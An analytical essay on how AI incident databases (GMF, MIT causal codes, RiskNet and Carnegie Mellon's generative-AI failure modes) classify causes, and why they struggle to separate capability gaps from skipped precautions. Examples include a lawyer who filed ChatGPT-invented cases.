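Pittaras and McGregor did not publish separate confidence figures for failure causes, but the averages allow a rough estimate. These work out to about 304 labels (49 goals, 100 technologies and 155 failure causes), of which about 148 were "known". Goals are nearly always known. If all 49 were, only 99 of the other 255 labels were "known", or 39 per cent. Most of the causal coding was probably informed guesswork, as its designers said they expected.

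Pittaras and McGregor attribute the high number of causes per incident partly to failures with several causes, as when nobody can properly diagnose a biased model because its workings are opaque. But two "potential" labels on the same incident may also be competing explanations, only one of which is true, and both cases are counted the same way.

The database's GMF page now gives these as the most common failure labels:

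| "Known" failure | Incidents | "Potential" failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Outsiders can often see a generalization failure, in which a system that handled familiar inputs goes wrong on new ones, and they can see a chatbot producing misinformation, but they usually can't see a training set. "Limited dataset" and "underfitting" (a model too simple, or too little trained, to capture the pattern in its data) appear only in the "potential" column. The faults that annotators are least sure of therefore mostly depend on what the developer did before release, which is where a coder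 would look for a skipped precaution.

Even a GMF label assigned with certainty does not settle whether an incident was a process failure. The hospital transcription tool described earlier might have a "limited dataset" because nobody had ever recorded speech on a noisy ward, or because its vendor had declined to buy recordings that were on sale. "Unsafe exposure or access" sounds closest to a process failure, since somebody usually decides who can use a system, but the label does not show whether there was a workable way to restrict access. GMF identifies what failed in more detail than CSET's categories do, but it does not record whether a remedy was available or whether someone decided against using it.

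The counts also cover a small and unrepresentative part of the database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues found GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents. By June 17, 2026, the AIID held 1,505 incidents, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). If the number of labelled incidents had not changed, coverage would be back to about 12.5 per cent, almost exactly its initial level. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors fill in the optional taxonomy fields inconsistently and that most reports have none filled in. Paeth and colleagues add that GMF does not suit incidents without a technical fault, such as deliberate deepfakes.

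The coded incidents also seem to be mostly older ones. Autonomous driving is the most common goal, with 37 incidents, while chatbots account for only 18. Sidhu and colleagues warn that categories based on technology become outdated, and that a scheme designed before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's open list avoids that problem because annotators can add labels. But an incident coded in 2022 will not have a label added in 2025 unless an annotator recodes it, so a label's count may rise only because the label is new.

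### Inferring causes from earlier inferences

The last step of the procedure is circular, because past failure labels, F_H, help determine the new one. Suppose annotators have coded ten translation incidents and labeled eight of them "limited dataset", because experts generally blame bad translations on scarce data. The annotator of an eleventh incident takes this rate as evidence and applies the same label. The count is now nine out of eleven, although nobody has learned anything about any system's training data. The annotator has counted the experts' general belief twice, once directly as T and once through F_H.

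It is reasonable to use past cases, as a doctor does when starting from the knowledge that most coughs in January are colds. But the doctor's figures come from confirmed diagnoses, whereas many GMF labels are unconfirmed.

Paeth and colleagues, who include both Pittaras and McGregor, reply that every label comes with its snippet and rationale, so other people can review the reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the label. Researchers can also analyse "known" and "potential" labels separately. Incident 72 gives this reply some support, because readers of the record can see the word "Presumably" and a snippet about Arabic in general, and can discount the inference accordingly. They couldn't do that if the record gave only the code "limited training data".

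However, a reviewer needs new information to replace a weak inference, and in this case Facebook has it. Analyzing only "known" labels does not fully remove the circularity either, because Pittaras and McGregor instruct annotators to choose the confidence label based on everything they have gathered, including past incidents. Enough earlier guesses could therefore turn a "potential" cause into a "known" one. A stricter rule would reserve "known" for causes supported by a report on the incident itself.

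Agreement between annotators would not prove that an incident's cause is clear. In the 2023 version, Pittaras and McGregor treat strong disagreement as a sign that the cause is obscure, which is sensible if people judge independently. But they planned to show new annotators the labels that others had assigned, so disagreement could fall without the cause becoming clearer. Neither version of the paper reports a measure of agreement such as kappa.

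Annotators also have little time for each incident. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that annotating one takes 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator has to create new labels and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already exist, depending on the number and length of the reports. A few minutes may be enough to recognise a familiar kind of fault, but not to find out what a developer knew and which tests it ran, even where the reports contain such details.

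### The plan to add organisational perspectives

Pittaras and McGregor wrote that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, not only technical ones, and that safe design depends on organisational processes as well as engineering. They planned to add the perspectives of experts in AI governance, ethics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

The published taxonomy shows no sign that this happened. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that how to identify non-technical causes was still under discussion. As of 2026, the GMF page has fields for goals, technologies and technical failures, with their snippets and comments, but none for organisational causes. It lists only Pittaras, as maintainer, and McGregor, as contributor.

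An organisational field would be easy to add but often hard to fill in. Sidhu and colleagues list the records that could show whether procedural gaps contributed to an incident, including documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks, and the steps by which managers approved a decision. Journalists rarely see these records. But press reports sometimes contain the necessary fact, such as that the Israeli police did not consult an Arabic speaker, which an annotator with an organisational field could have recorded in 2022.

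## MIT's entity, intent and timing codes

Experts have to work out GMF labels one incident at a time, so few incidents have them. Many more incidents have MIT codes because a language model assigns them. Each incident gets three codes: whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's deployment. The MIT group calls this a causal taxonomy but designed it for risks described in the literature, and the codes work differently on events.

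### From pathways to dangerous AI to three codes

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause. Three of the four causes are external: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone designs it badly by mistake, or the environment interferes, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware. The fourth, "independently", is internal and covers systems that modify themselves. Yampolskiy was thinking mainly of future systems, and some of the eight resulting pathways are speculative, such as one involving an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal.

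Ordinary faults belong under "by mistake". Yampolskiy's examples include a system that misinterprets a spoken command because two phrases sound alike, much like the hospital tool that wrote "fifty" for "fifteen". But this category doesn't separate avoidable mistakes from unavoidable ones. It includes both simple bugs, which programmers have many established ways to find, and goals that conflict with human values, which nobody in 2015 could reliably rule out in a very capable system.

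Slattery and colleagues started from this matrix because it was widely cited, simple and adequately defined. They used best-fit framework synthesis, which involves coding material with an existing framework and revising the framework until most of the material fits. They first split Yampolskiy's causes into two fields, one for cause (internal or external to the AI) and one for intent. Three of them tried these fields on a set of risks and had trouble deciding how far "cause" extended. They replaced it with "actor", which became "entity" in the final version, so the causal taxonomy has no field for cause as such.

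After three rounds of revision, the definitions were as follows:

- **Entity**: a decision or action by humans, or by an AI system, causes the risk.
- **Intent**: the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
- **Timing**: the risk occurs before deployment or after it, where deployment means that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

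Each code also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit both main options.

Two of Yampolskiy's ideas changed in MIT's codes. His matrix attributes a misheard command to poor design, an external cause, and treats only self-modification as internal. Under the entity code, the same error can count as the AI's own action. Yampolskiy also asked when a system became dangerous, whereas the timing code records when the risk occurs. If a vendor builds a fault into a tool in 2023 and the fault harms a patient in 2025, the tool became dangerous before deployment but the harm occurred afterwards. Yampolskiy did not apply this distinction strictly, since he also listed undetected bugs under post-deployment mistakes.

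### What the codes measure in the literature

Slattery and colleagues' original search found 17,288 documents, of which 43 qualified. By the 2025 version of their preprint, they had 65 documents containing 1,612 risks. They coded 1,390 of them, leaving out 135 that had too little detail and 87 that did not meet their definition of a risk.

Only one reviewer coded each risk, so agreement between coders could not be measured. The reviewer was told to code each risk as its source presented it, without guessing at the intended meaning. This keeps the reviewer's opinions out, but it makes the entity code depend on the source's wording. As Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, some writers on bias ultimately blame developers and designers but use phrases such as "the model generates", and the reviewer then had to code the AI as the cause.

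Writers presented 41 per cent of risks as caused by AI and 39 per cent as caused by humans. They presented about a third as intentional and about a third as unintentional. The most common combination was a human causing harm intentionally after deployment (18 per cent), followed by an AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment (15 per cent). Slattery and colleagues expanded the repository in the 2026 journal version but kept the same three codes.

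### Moving the codes to reported events

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) describes a tool that applies these codes to the AIID. For each incident, the tool sends the press reports to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, which summarises the incident, identifies the harms, and assigns the three causal codes and a risk domain. A second request rates the severity of each harm using only the structured information from the first. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. The causal codes lack this protection because the model assigns them while reading the full reports, including the commentary.

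The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the resulting counts for 988 incidents. The table compares them with the shares among described risks.

| Code | Option | Described risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 41% | 699 (71%) |
| | Human | 39% | 281 (28%) |
| | Other | 20% | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| | Intentional | 34% | 416 (42%) |
| | Other | 31% | 12 (1%) |
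| Timing | Post-deployment | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| | Pre-deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |
| | Other | 25% | 8 (1%) |

The column for described risks reflects what experts write, while the other counts reported events.

"Other" has almost disappeared, partly because events are more specific than risks. "AI may have unfair bias" could describe something deliberate or accidental, but a story about a particular lender's software usually suggests one or the other. The language model may also be choosing an option when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. CSET's human annotators marked intent as unclear in 24 of their first 100 incidents, compared with 12 of 988 here. The definitions and incidents differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model seldom leaves intent open. Mylius's tool also gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information,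 but the database's page doesn't break down the counts by confidence.

Of the three codes, timing differs most between risks and incidents. A risk can arise during a model's training, but an incident requires a harm or near harm, and few people are exposed to a system before it is in use. Nearly all incidents are therefore post-deployment, almost by definition.

Entropy, a measure of how much one learns on average from being told a code, puts a number on this. For options with shares p, it is

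H = −Σ p log₂ p

in units called bits. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. A code with three equally common options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the most that three options can carry. For timing in the AIID, the shares are 0.970, 0.022 and 0.008, which gives 0.22 bits. The same calculation gives about 0.93 bits for entity and 1.07 for intent. Among described risks the timing code carries about 1.3 bits, so it was a reasonable thing to record there. In the AIID, someone who wrote "post-deployment" on every incident without reading any of them would match the existing code 97 per cent of the time.

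### The tracker's figures and its validation

The codes also appear on the AI Incident Tracker, a set of interactive charts that MIT maintains as part of its AI Risk Initiative. By November 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 AIID incidents, and the company Arcola AI was running the language model pipeline. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents are intentional and only 2 per cent are pre-deployment. The largest domain is malicious actors, which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

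"About half" is higher than the 42 per cent coded as intentional among the 988 incidents on the AIID's page. If the older incidents kept their codes, roughly six in ten of the newer ones must have been coded as intentional. That is plausible given the number of deepfakes, but changes to the pipeline could explain some of the difference.

MIT has made two different statements about how well the pipeline works. On the tracker's home page, it says that spot-checks have helped improve the tool but that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Elsewhere on the site, including the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page as it stood in December 2026, it says that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article is forthcoming. The home page may be out of date, or the group may not regard the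 comparison with experts as a full validation. Until the article appears, outsiders don't know how many incidents the experts coded, which codes they checked, or how often they agreed.

The comparison with experts is also a weaker test than it sounds. Suppose two experts each code intent correctly 90 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two options. Both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 1 per cent, so they agree in 82 per cent. Suppose also that the consensus they reach after discussion is always right. A language model that agreed with this consensus 82 per cent of the time would match the experts' rate of agreement with each other, but it would be wrong in 18 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as either expert.

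Results for one code are also a poor guide to results for another. On timing, two coders who each marked 97 per cent of incidents as post-deployment would agree about 94 per cent of the time by chance. The only published error figure is for severity, with none for entity or intent. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that around 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and called the tool a proof of concept.

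### Why an unsolved problem and a skipped test look the same

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have trouble distinguishing capability gaps from process failures. The hospital transcription tool could have recorded the wrong dose because of an unsolved problem or because its vendor skipped a routine noise test. Either way, a press report would probably include only that the tool was in use, that it recorded the wrong dose and that nobody intended the error, so the codes would normally be AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

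A strict reading of the definitions would sometimes give a different result. Choosing poor training data counts as a human cause under the entity definition, and a vulnerability that results from a coding error counts as pre-deployment under the timing definition. By analogy, the skipped noise test should be coded as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. But the coder would have to know about the test, and the definitions don't consistently support this coding. Their example of an unintentional risk, "an AI system inadvertently developing biases due to incomplete training data", attributes a very similar fault to the AI.

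The counts suggest that this strict reading is rare in practice. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are pre-deployment, so at most 22 can have the combination that fits a skipped test. Process failures could still account for more than 2 per cent of incidents, because some cause harm only after deployment. The Arkansas care-hours error was a process failure, but people lost their care after the state had put the software into use.

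Coding every incident strictly would not solve the problem either. A "human" code for poor training data, like GMF's "limited dataset" label, would not show whether the developer could have obtained better data.

The entity code records what caused an incident, so the 699 incidents coded to AI may still have been preventable by people. Slattery and colleagues point out that many risks are presented as being about AI even though reducing them would require people to change how they design, develop, govern or use it.

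### Lack of capability and governance failure

The MIT group's second set of categories, its domain taxonomy, sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The names of two subdomains, 7.3 ("lack of capability or robustness") and 6.5 ("governance failure"), suggest the missing distinction between a capability gap and a process failure.

But 7.3 covers almost any system that fails to do its job. Slattery and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

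1. The system lacks a skill it needs, or has it only in a poor form.
2. It meets conditions that its training did not prepare it for.
3. Noise, invalid inputs or an attacker's inputs upset it.
4. Its designers overlooked something, made an error or left a bug in it.

The fourth includes many process failures, such as a lack of technical safeguards against unintended uses, which a developer could often have added. The first three, like CSET's old robustness label, describe how the system fails but not whether anyone knew how to prevent it.

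Subdomain 6.5 covers inadequate regulation and oversight that doesn't keep pace with AI, so it is mostly about regulators. Slattery and colleagues give three reasons for such failures: it is hard to decide who is liable when AI causes harm, AI changes faster than legislation, and companies know more about their systems than regulators do. A hospital that ignored its own rule about checking doses would not obviously belong here. Companies that cut corners on safety to stay ahead of rivals come under 6.4 (competitive dynamics), and users who trust a system too much come under 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use).

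Process failures are therefore spread over several subdomains, and each risk or incident gets only the most relevant one. In the AIID, 253 incidents are in subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). The five largest domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents, so the other two, one of which contains governance failure, have at most 40 between them. These figures can't show that capability gaps outnumber process failures by at least six to one, because neither measures what that comparison needs.

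The literature shows the same mixture. Writers attributed 66 per cent of the risks they described in 7.3 to AI and 19 per cent to human decisions, so the subdomain probably doesn't consist only of technical limits that nobody could overcome.

### A falling share of capability failures

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportions of intentional incidents, human-caused incidents and fraud rose. These proportions cannot show whether AI systems have become more reliable.

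Suppose a database gained 200 incidents in one year, 100 of them in subdomain 7.3, and a few years later gained 500 in a year, 150 of them in 7.3. The number of 7.3 incidents would have risen by half, but their share would have fallen from 50 to 30 per cent because all other incidents, mostly deepfakes and scams, rose from 100 to 350. Something like this may well have happened in the AIID, since the group also reports that incidents involving systems for generating video, voices or images have increased dramatically since 2022 and now make up around half of the total.

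Part of the decline may come from how the categories divide errors. A chatbot that invents a legal citation has failed to perform reliably, which would fit 7.3, but it has also produced false information, which would fit 3.1. An incident can have only one of the two codes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* page, as of April 2026, listed false or misleading information among the subdomains whose share had risen each year since 2022. As chatbots spread, some failures that would once have counted as a lack of capability may have been coded as 3.1. The group's newer summary of the trends mentions the rise in fraud but not in false information.

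A fall in the actual number of 7.3 incidents would be more informative, although we would still need figures on use to interpret it. The number could also fall because journalists lose interest in chatbot errors once these become familiar. Even a real fall in the failure rate could mean either that researchers found new methods, which would reduce capability gaps, or that companies started to apply the methods they already had, which would reduce process failures. Both would lower the count for 7.3, so the count alone couldn't show which had happened.

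### RiskNet: the same codes on a larger scale

The AIID depends on volunteers and editors. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection from about 683 million news records in English and Chinese, together with the AIID and AIAAIC collections. They filtered the records by keyword, used a language model to pick out reports of specific AI incidents, and grouped the reports that described the same event. This left 264,776 reports in 54,386 groups. Almost 30 per cent of the groups contain a single report.

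There are probably fewer incidents than groups. On a test set of 351 known incidents, the grouping method produced 476 groups, because it tended to split one incident into several. If it did so at the same rate everywhere, the true number of incidents would be about 40,000. Zhang and colleagues chose a rule that splits too much because a looser one had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single group.

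Zhang and colleagues then assigned the MIT codes, starting with a benchmark of 2,285 incidents. A language model suggested labels, two experts reviewed each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts' kappa was 0.74, which is good, but both started from the same suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement. Zhang and colleagues also report only one kappa for all six things they coded.

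The model that labelled the full collection, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, scored as follows on the benchmark's test cases:

| Code | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 80% | 0.53 |
| Intent | 78% | 0.54 |
| Timing | 94% | 0.34 |

F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A low F1 next to a high accuracy usually means a model does well on the common option and badly on the rare ones. If the F1 for timing is an average over three options, a model that always answered "post-deployment" would score about 0.32, so this model did little better. The timing code has the same weakness here as in the AIID.

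About one in five incidents has the wrong entity or intent code. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels for aggregate analysis, not for judging individual cases. That is sensible, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If the model tends to code the AI as the cause whenever a report mentions a malfunction, that bias will be as strong in 54,000 groups as in 500.

Lack of capability or robustness is the most common subdomain in RiskNet, at 19.8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the AIID. Cyberattacks and weapons come second at 18.2 per cent, but that subdomain is not among the AIID's five largest. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because an incident in RiskNet can have several subdomains. The difference also shows how much the figures depend on a database's news sources. Two thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from one licensed collection of negative news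 from China.

For each report in RiskNet, the language model extracts a short description of the event's cause, which might occasionally mention a missed check or a disabled safeguard. Zhang and colleagues use these descriptions to match reports of the same event, but don't sort them by type of cause. Someone could search them for precautions, although a description drawn from a news story can include only what the journalist found out.

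### Separating misuse from accidents

The intent code is the most useful of the three. It divides the AIID's incidents fairly evenly, which matters in practice because a bank that loses money to a cloned voice needs different help from one whose own chatbot misquotes interest rates. It can also avoid Hoffmann's difficulty in telling harm by design from misuse, because someone made the fake image deliberately in either case.

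Writers on AI risk mostly agree on which risks are deliberate, so the intent code captures a distinction that people already make. They presented between 81 and 90 per cent of risks in the three subdomains for malicious actors as intentional, and 80 per cent of unfair discrimination risks as unintentional.

The entity code is less reliable for this purpose. The AIID has 416 intentional incidents but only 281 with a human as the cause and 8 marked "other", so at least 127 intentional incidents must have an AI coded as the cause. Some of these may be deepfakes that a person requested and an AI system produced. Filtering by "human" alone could therefore miss incidents of misuse.

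"Intentional" is also broader than "malicious". It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an employer who uses scheduling software to cut staff hours, and expects the cuts, could fit the definition. At least 133 of the intentional incidents fall outside the malicious actors domain.

Misuse can involve a process failure too, so a search for skipped precautions that covers only the 560 accidents left after filtering out intentional incidents could miss some. For example, a company might sell a voice-cloning service without the consent check that its competitors use, and a fraudster might clone a customer's voice with it. The incident would probably be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment, which describes the fraudster but doesn't record the company's missing check.

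## Failure modes in 499 generative AI incidents

Unlike the three MIT codes, an earlier taxonomy had a category for missing safeguards. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers often debate whether an AI product is ethical before asking whether it works. They reviewed 283 publicly reported incidents and sorted the failures into four classes:

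- **Impossible tasks**: no system could do the job, in principle or in practice.
- **Engineering failures**: the developer made mistakes in design or implementation, or left out safety features.
- **Post-deployment failures**: the system met conditions, attacks or interactions that its developer had not planned for.
- **Communication failures**: the vendor overstated or misrepresented what the product could do.

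"Missing safety features", a subclass of engineering failures, nearly describes a process failure. It would fit the hospital's transcription tool if the vendor had given doctors no way to confirm a dose. A coder would still need to find out whether such a feature was known and available when the vendor built the tool. Impossible tasks resemble capability gaps.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University adapted this taxonomy to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They split implementation failures into more specific kinds, such as hallucination, where a system presents false claims as fact. Raji and colleagues had concentrated on engineering, so Li and colleagues also added failures in how people use AI, with MIT's causal codes helping to prompt further ideas.

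### How two researchers coded the incidents

Li and colleagues combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of them trained together on a random 10 per cent of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. The table lists the 14 failure modes they found and the number of incidents in each.

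| Stage | Failure mode | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (112) | Problematic data collection and use | The developer gathers data indiscriminately, for example without consent | 86 |
| | Poor quality training data | The data is biased, lopsided or badly cleaned | 25 |
| | Resource demands | Training or running the system costs too much in physical or human resources | 3 |
| Development and evaluation (118) | Hallucination | The system presents false claims as fact | 56 |
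| | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output falls short of users' expectations, for example because it is gibberish | 36 |
| | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | The system misbehaves when someone writes a prompt to trick it | 19 |
| | Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or causes a new problem | 13 |
| | Failure of commonsense reasoning | The system makes an error of basic logic | 2 |
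| Release (9) | Unanticipated use | The developer overlooks a plausible use | 6 |
| | Lack of transparency | The developer does not make the system's limits clear to users | 3 |
| Use (301) | Malicious use | Someone uses the system to harm others | 198 |
| | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Someone uses AI where people expected human work | 80 |
| | Improper use | Someone uses AI for professional work and does not properly review the output | 23 |
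| | Contested use | It is unclear whether anyone used AI | 7 |

Some stage totals are smaller than the sum of their failure-mode counts, apparently because an incident with two modes in the same stage counts only once towards the total.

Improper use is the clearest process failure in any of the codings described so far, because its definition includes failing to review the output. But it applies only to users. No mode in the table covers a developer who left out a safeguard, since "failure of safety guardrails" requires an existing safeguard to fail. The "missing safety features" of the older taxonomy therefore have no direct equivalent among the 14 modes. The two release modes concern things a developer should have done, but they account for only nine incidents.

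Hallucination looks more like a capability gap, though the label would also fit cases where a developer ignored a known fix. Problematic data collection often fits neither description. In one such incident, OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The company reportedly knew that this was legally questionable but believed it was fair use. It made the decision deliberately, and there was no malfunction to prevent.

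Malicious use accounts for 40 per cent of the incidents and is the most common failure mode for every type of output except text. But Li and colleagues acknowledge the same press bias Hoffmann described. They also expect faults in design and development to be under-reported, partly because companies need not disclose problems they find in their own tests.

Li and colleagues do not report how often the two coders agreed before their discussions. In a later study with a similar method, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. For failure modes, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failure modes as provisional.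 The distinction between improper and malicious use was among those the coders agreed on least. The two studies used different categories, so the figure may not apply to the 499 incidents.

### The most proximate cause

The coding scheme defines a failure mode as the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", but it also requires coders to record all the modes that apply. These instructions are in tension, and the results fit the first better. The 14 counts add up to 557, or 1.12 per incident. If every incident has at least one mode, at most 58 of the 499 can have more than one. GMF's annotators, who looked for every plausible technical cause, assigned more than three times as many per incident.

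A fraud against China's tax authority shows what the proximate-cause rule can leave out. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a conference presentation of the study, Li and Bickersteth (2025) describe how two men used deepfake videos to get past the authority's facial recognition, then issued fake invoices that cost it about 500 million yuan ($76 million). The only failure mode assigned is malicious use, which covers what the fraudsters did but not the failure of the identity check, on which the fraud depended. If a better check was available at the time, the authority's choice of system may have been a process failure.

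Because Jiao and colleagues allow only one failure mode per incident, their counts can also exclude a procedural failure when a technical one occurred too. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a failure of robustness and reliability. In their account, the detector's error was ordinary, and the incident was severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response. They mention the missing confirmation as a contributing failure but do not count it.

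When reports did not establish whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. This is reasonable for a list of possible harms, but a count of causes may then include incidents with no failure to explain, such as this one if a vet would have given the same advice. Li and colleagues do not say how many incidents they coded this way. Jiao and colleagues flagged such cases instead, but their coders agreed only moderately on when to apply the flag, with a kappa of 0.58.

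### A court motion with three invented cases

In a few incidents, Li and colleagues recorded both a technical failure and a human one. The main examples are court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. Li and colleagues use one from Colorado in their presentation, *Incident 615* in the AI Incident Database.

In April 2023 a client hired the lawyer Zachariah Crabill to get a civil judgment set aside, according to a disciplinary decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases*. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Lawyer Cited Fake Cases in Motion Written with ChatGPT* reports that the judgment was for more than $30,000. Crabill had never researched, drafted and filed this kind of motion alone. He trusted the cases ChatGPT supplied because it had first answered some questions about Colorado law accurately,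 according to another post on The Volokh Conspiracy.

The motion, filed on May 4, cited three cases that ChatGPT had invented. Crabill had not read any of the cases it cited, according to KYGO's *Colorado lawyer fired, suspended from bar for using AI in court* (2024). JD Journal (2023) reports that Crabill realised the mistake on the day of the hearing and told a legal aide that the citations could not be found in LexisNexis, a standard legal database. One invented case had the same name as a real one, but the real case was from 2002, not 2014, and concerned an insurance dispute. Reading the real case would have exposed the error, but a search for the name alone might have reassured a lawyer.

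The court denied the motion. Crabill was later suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest stayed on completion of probation. The Volokh Conspiracy commented that the main problem seemed to be the cover-up, not the reliance on ChatGPT. The penalty's severity is therefore a poor measure of how serious the skipped check was.

ChatGPT invented cases, which was a capability gap because in 2023 nobody knew how to reliably stop a chatbot from doing this. Even AI tools sold for legal research have proved less reliable than their vendors suggest, as Pfefferkorn points out in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Crabill also filed the motion without reading the cases. This was a process failure because looking up a citation was an ordinary precaution, the database was available, and the check worked as soon as Crabill tried it.

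Li and colleagues code such incidents as both hallucination and improper use, and judge that both were necessary for the harm. Crabill's citations would have done no damage if the cases had been real, or if he had looked them up and left them out of the motion. The harm therefore cannot be split into percentage shares for each cause. In ten incidents of this kind, a chatbot that never invented cases would have prevented all ten, and so would lawyers who read what they cited.

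There were also reasons for the skipped check. The Washington Post's *These lawyers used ChatGPT to save time. They got fired and fined* (2023) describes Crabill as burned out, nervous and two years out of law school. *A lawyer fired after citing ChatGPT-generated fake cases is sticking with AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that ChatGPT had produced the motion in minutes and saved hours of work. An investigator might ask who at the firm was supervising a new lawyer's first motion of this kind, but "improper use" attributes the failure to the user and does not cover supervision.

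The choice of code can also depend on who was supposed to check the tool's output. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios to illustrate the failure modes for a survey of the US public, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, and had eight experts review them. In one, a driver contests a parking ticket with a letter from a legal advice tool, and the letter cites precedents that don't exist. They list this under lack of transparency, a failure by the developer, with hallucination as another plausible code. They list a scenario about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to research a client's divorce under improper use. The difference is defensible because a lawyer, unlike a driver, has a professional duty to check, but it means the coder is judging who was responsible as well as what happened.

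### Whether misuse calls for non-technical measures

Li and colleagues recommend prioritising non-technical measures that promote responsible use, including public disclosures, education about AI and careful regulation. Their two main reasons are that most of the incidents (301 of 499, or 60 per cent) involved use-related failures, and that where a harm needed two failures, preventing either one might have prevented the harm.

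If a harm needs both a malicious user and a tool that complies, making the tool refuse would prevent it just as deterring the user would. The 60 per cent figure doesn't show which is easier. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents in which someone made fake nude images, all coded as malicious use and none as technical failure. The codes would be the same whether a filter in the image generators would have stopped 60 of them or only five.

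There is some evidence that developers could have made such misuse harder. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that a few open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have become the dominant tools for making sexual videos of real people without their consent. It concludes that developers who release capable models without curating the training data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm that they could have reduced, though it concedes that no defence is perfect. This conclusion rests on a review of research into safeguards, not on a count of incidents that safeguards would have prevented. Still, it suggests that some incidents coded as malicious use also involved a process failure by a developer.

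Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Under CSET's scheme, an app made specifically to undress people in photographs would be harm by design, which is a separate category from misuse. Under Li and colleagues' coding, the same incident can count as malicious use, in which case the totals don't show the developer's role.

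Jiao and colleagues discuss a case of this kind from Almendralejo in Spain, where school students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates. They too code it as malicious use, but they place the decisive control earlier, in limits on what the app would generate. Across their collection, 447 incidents involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. The primary failure mode was malicious use in 100 of these and violation of contextual norms, which in their scheme mainly concerns unsuitable deployment, in 138. The share of incidents attributed to misuse therefore depends partly on what other categories a codebook offers.

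The boundary between technical and use-related failures is also unclear within the 14 modes. The Carnegie Mellon researchers dropped "lack of robustness against adversarial prompting" from their survey because it overlapped with malicious use and failure of safety guardrails. For example, when a user tricks a chatbot into giving harmful instructions, the user has acted maliciously and the chatbot's safeguards have failed. In the 2025 counts, the 19 incidents involving adversarial prompting fall under development and evaluation, although a person deliberately wrote the prompts.

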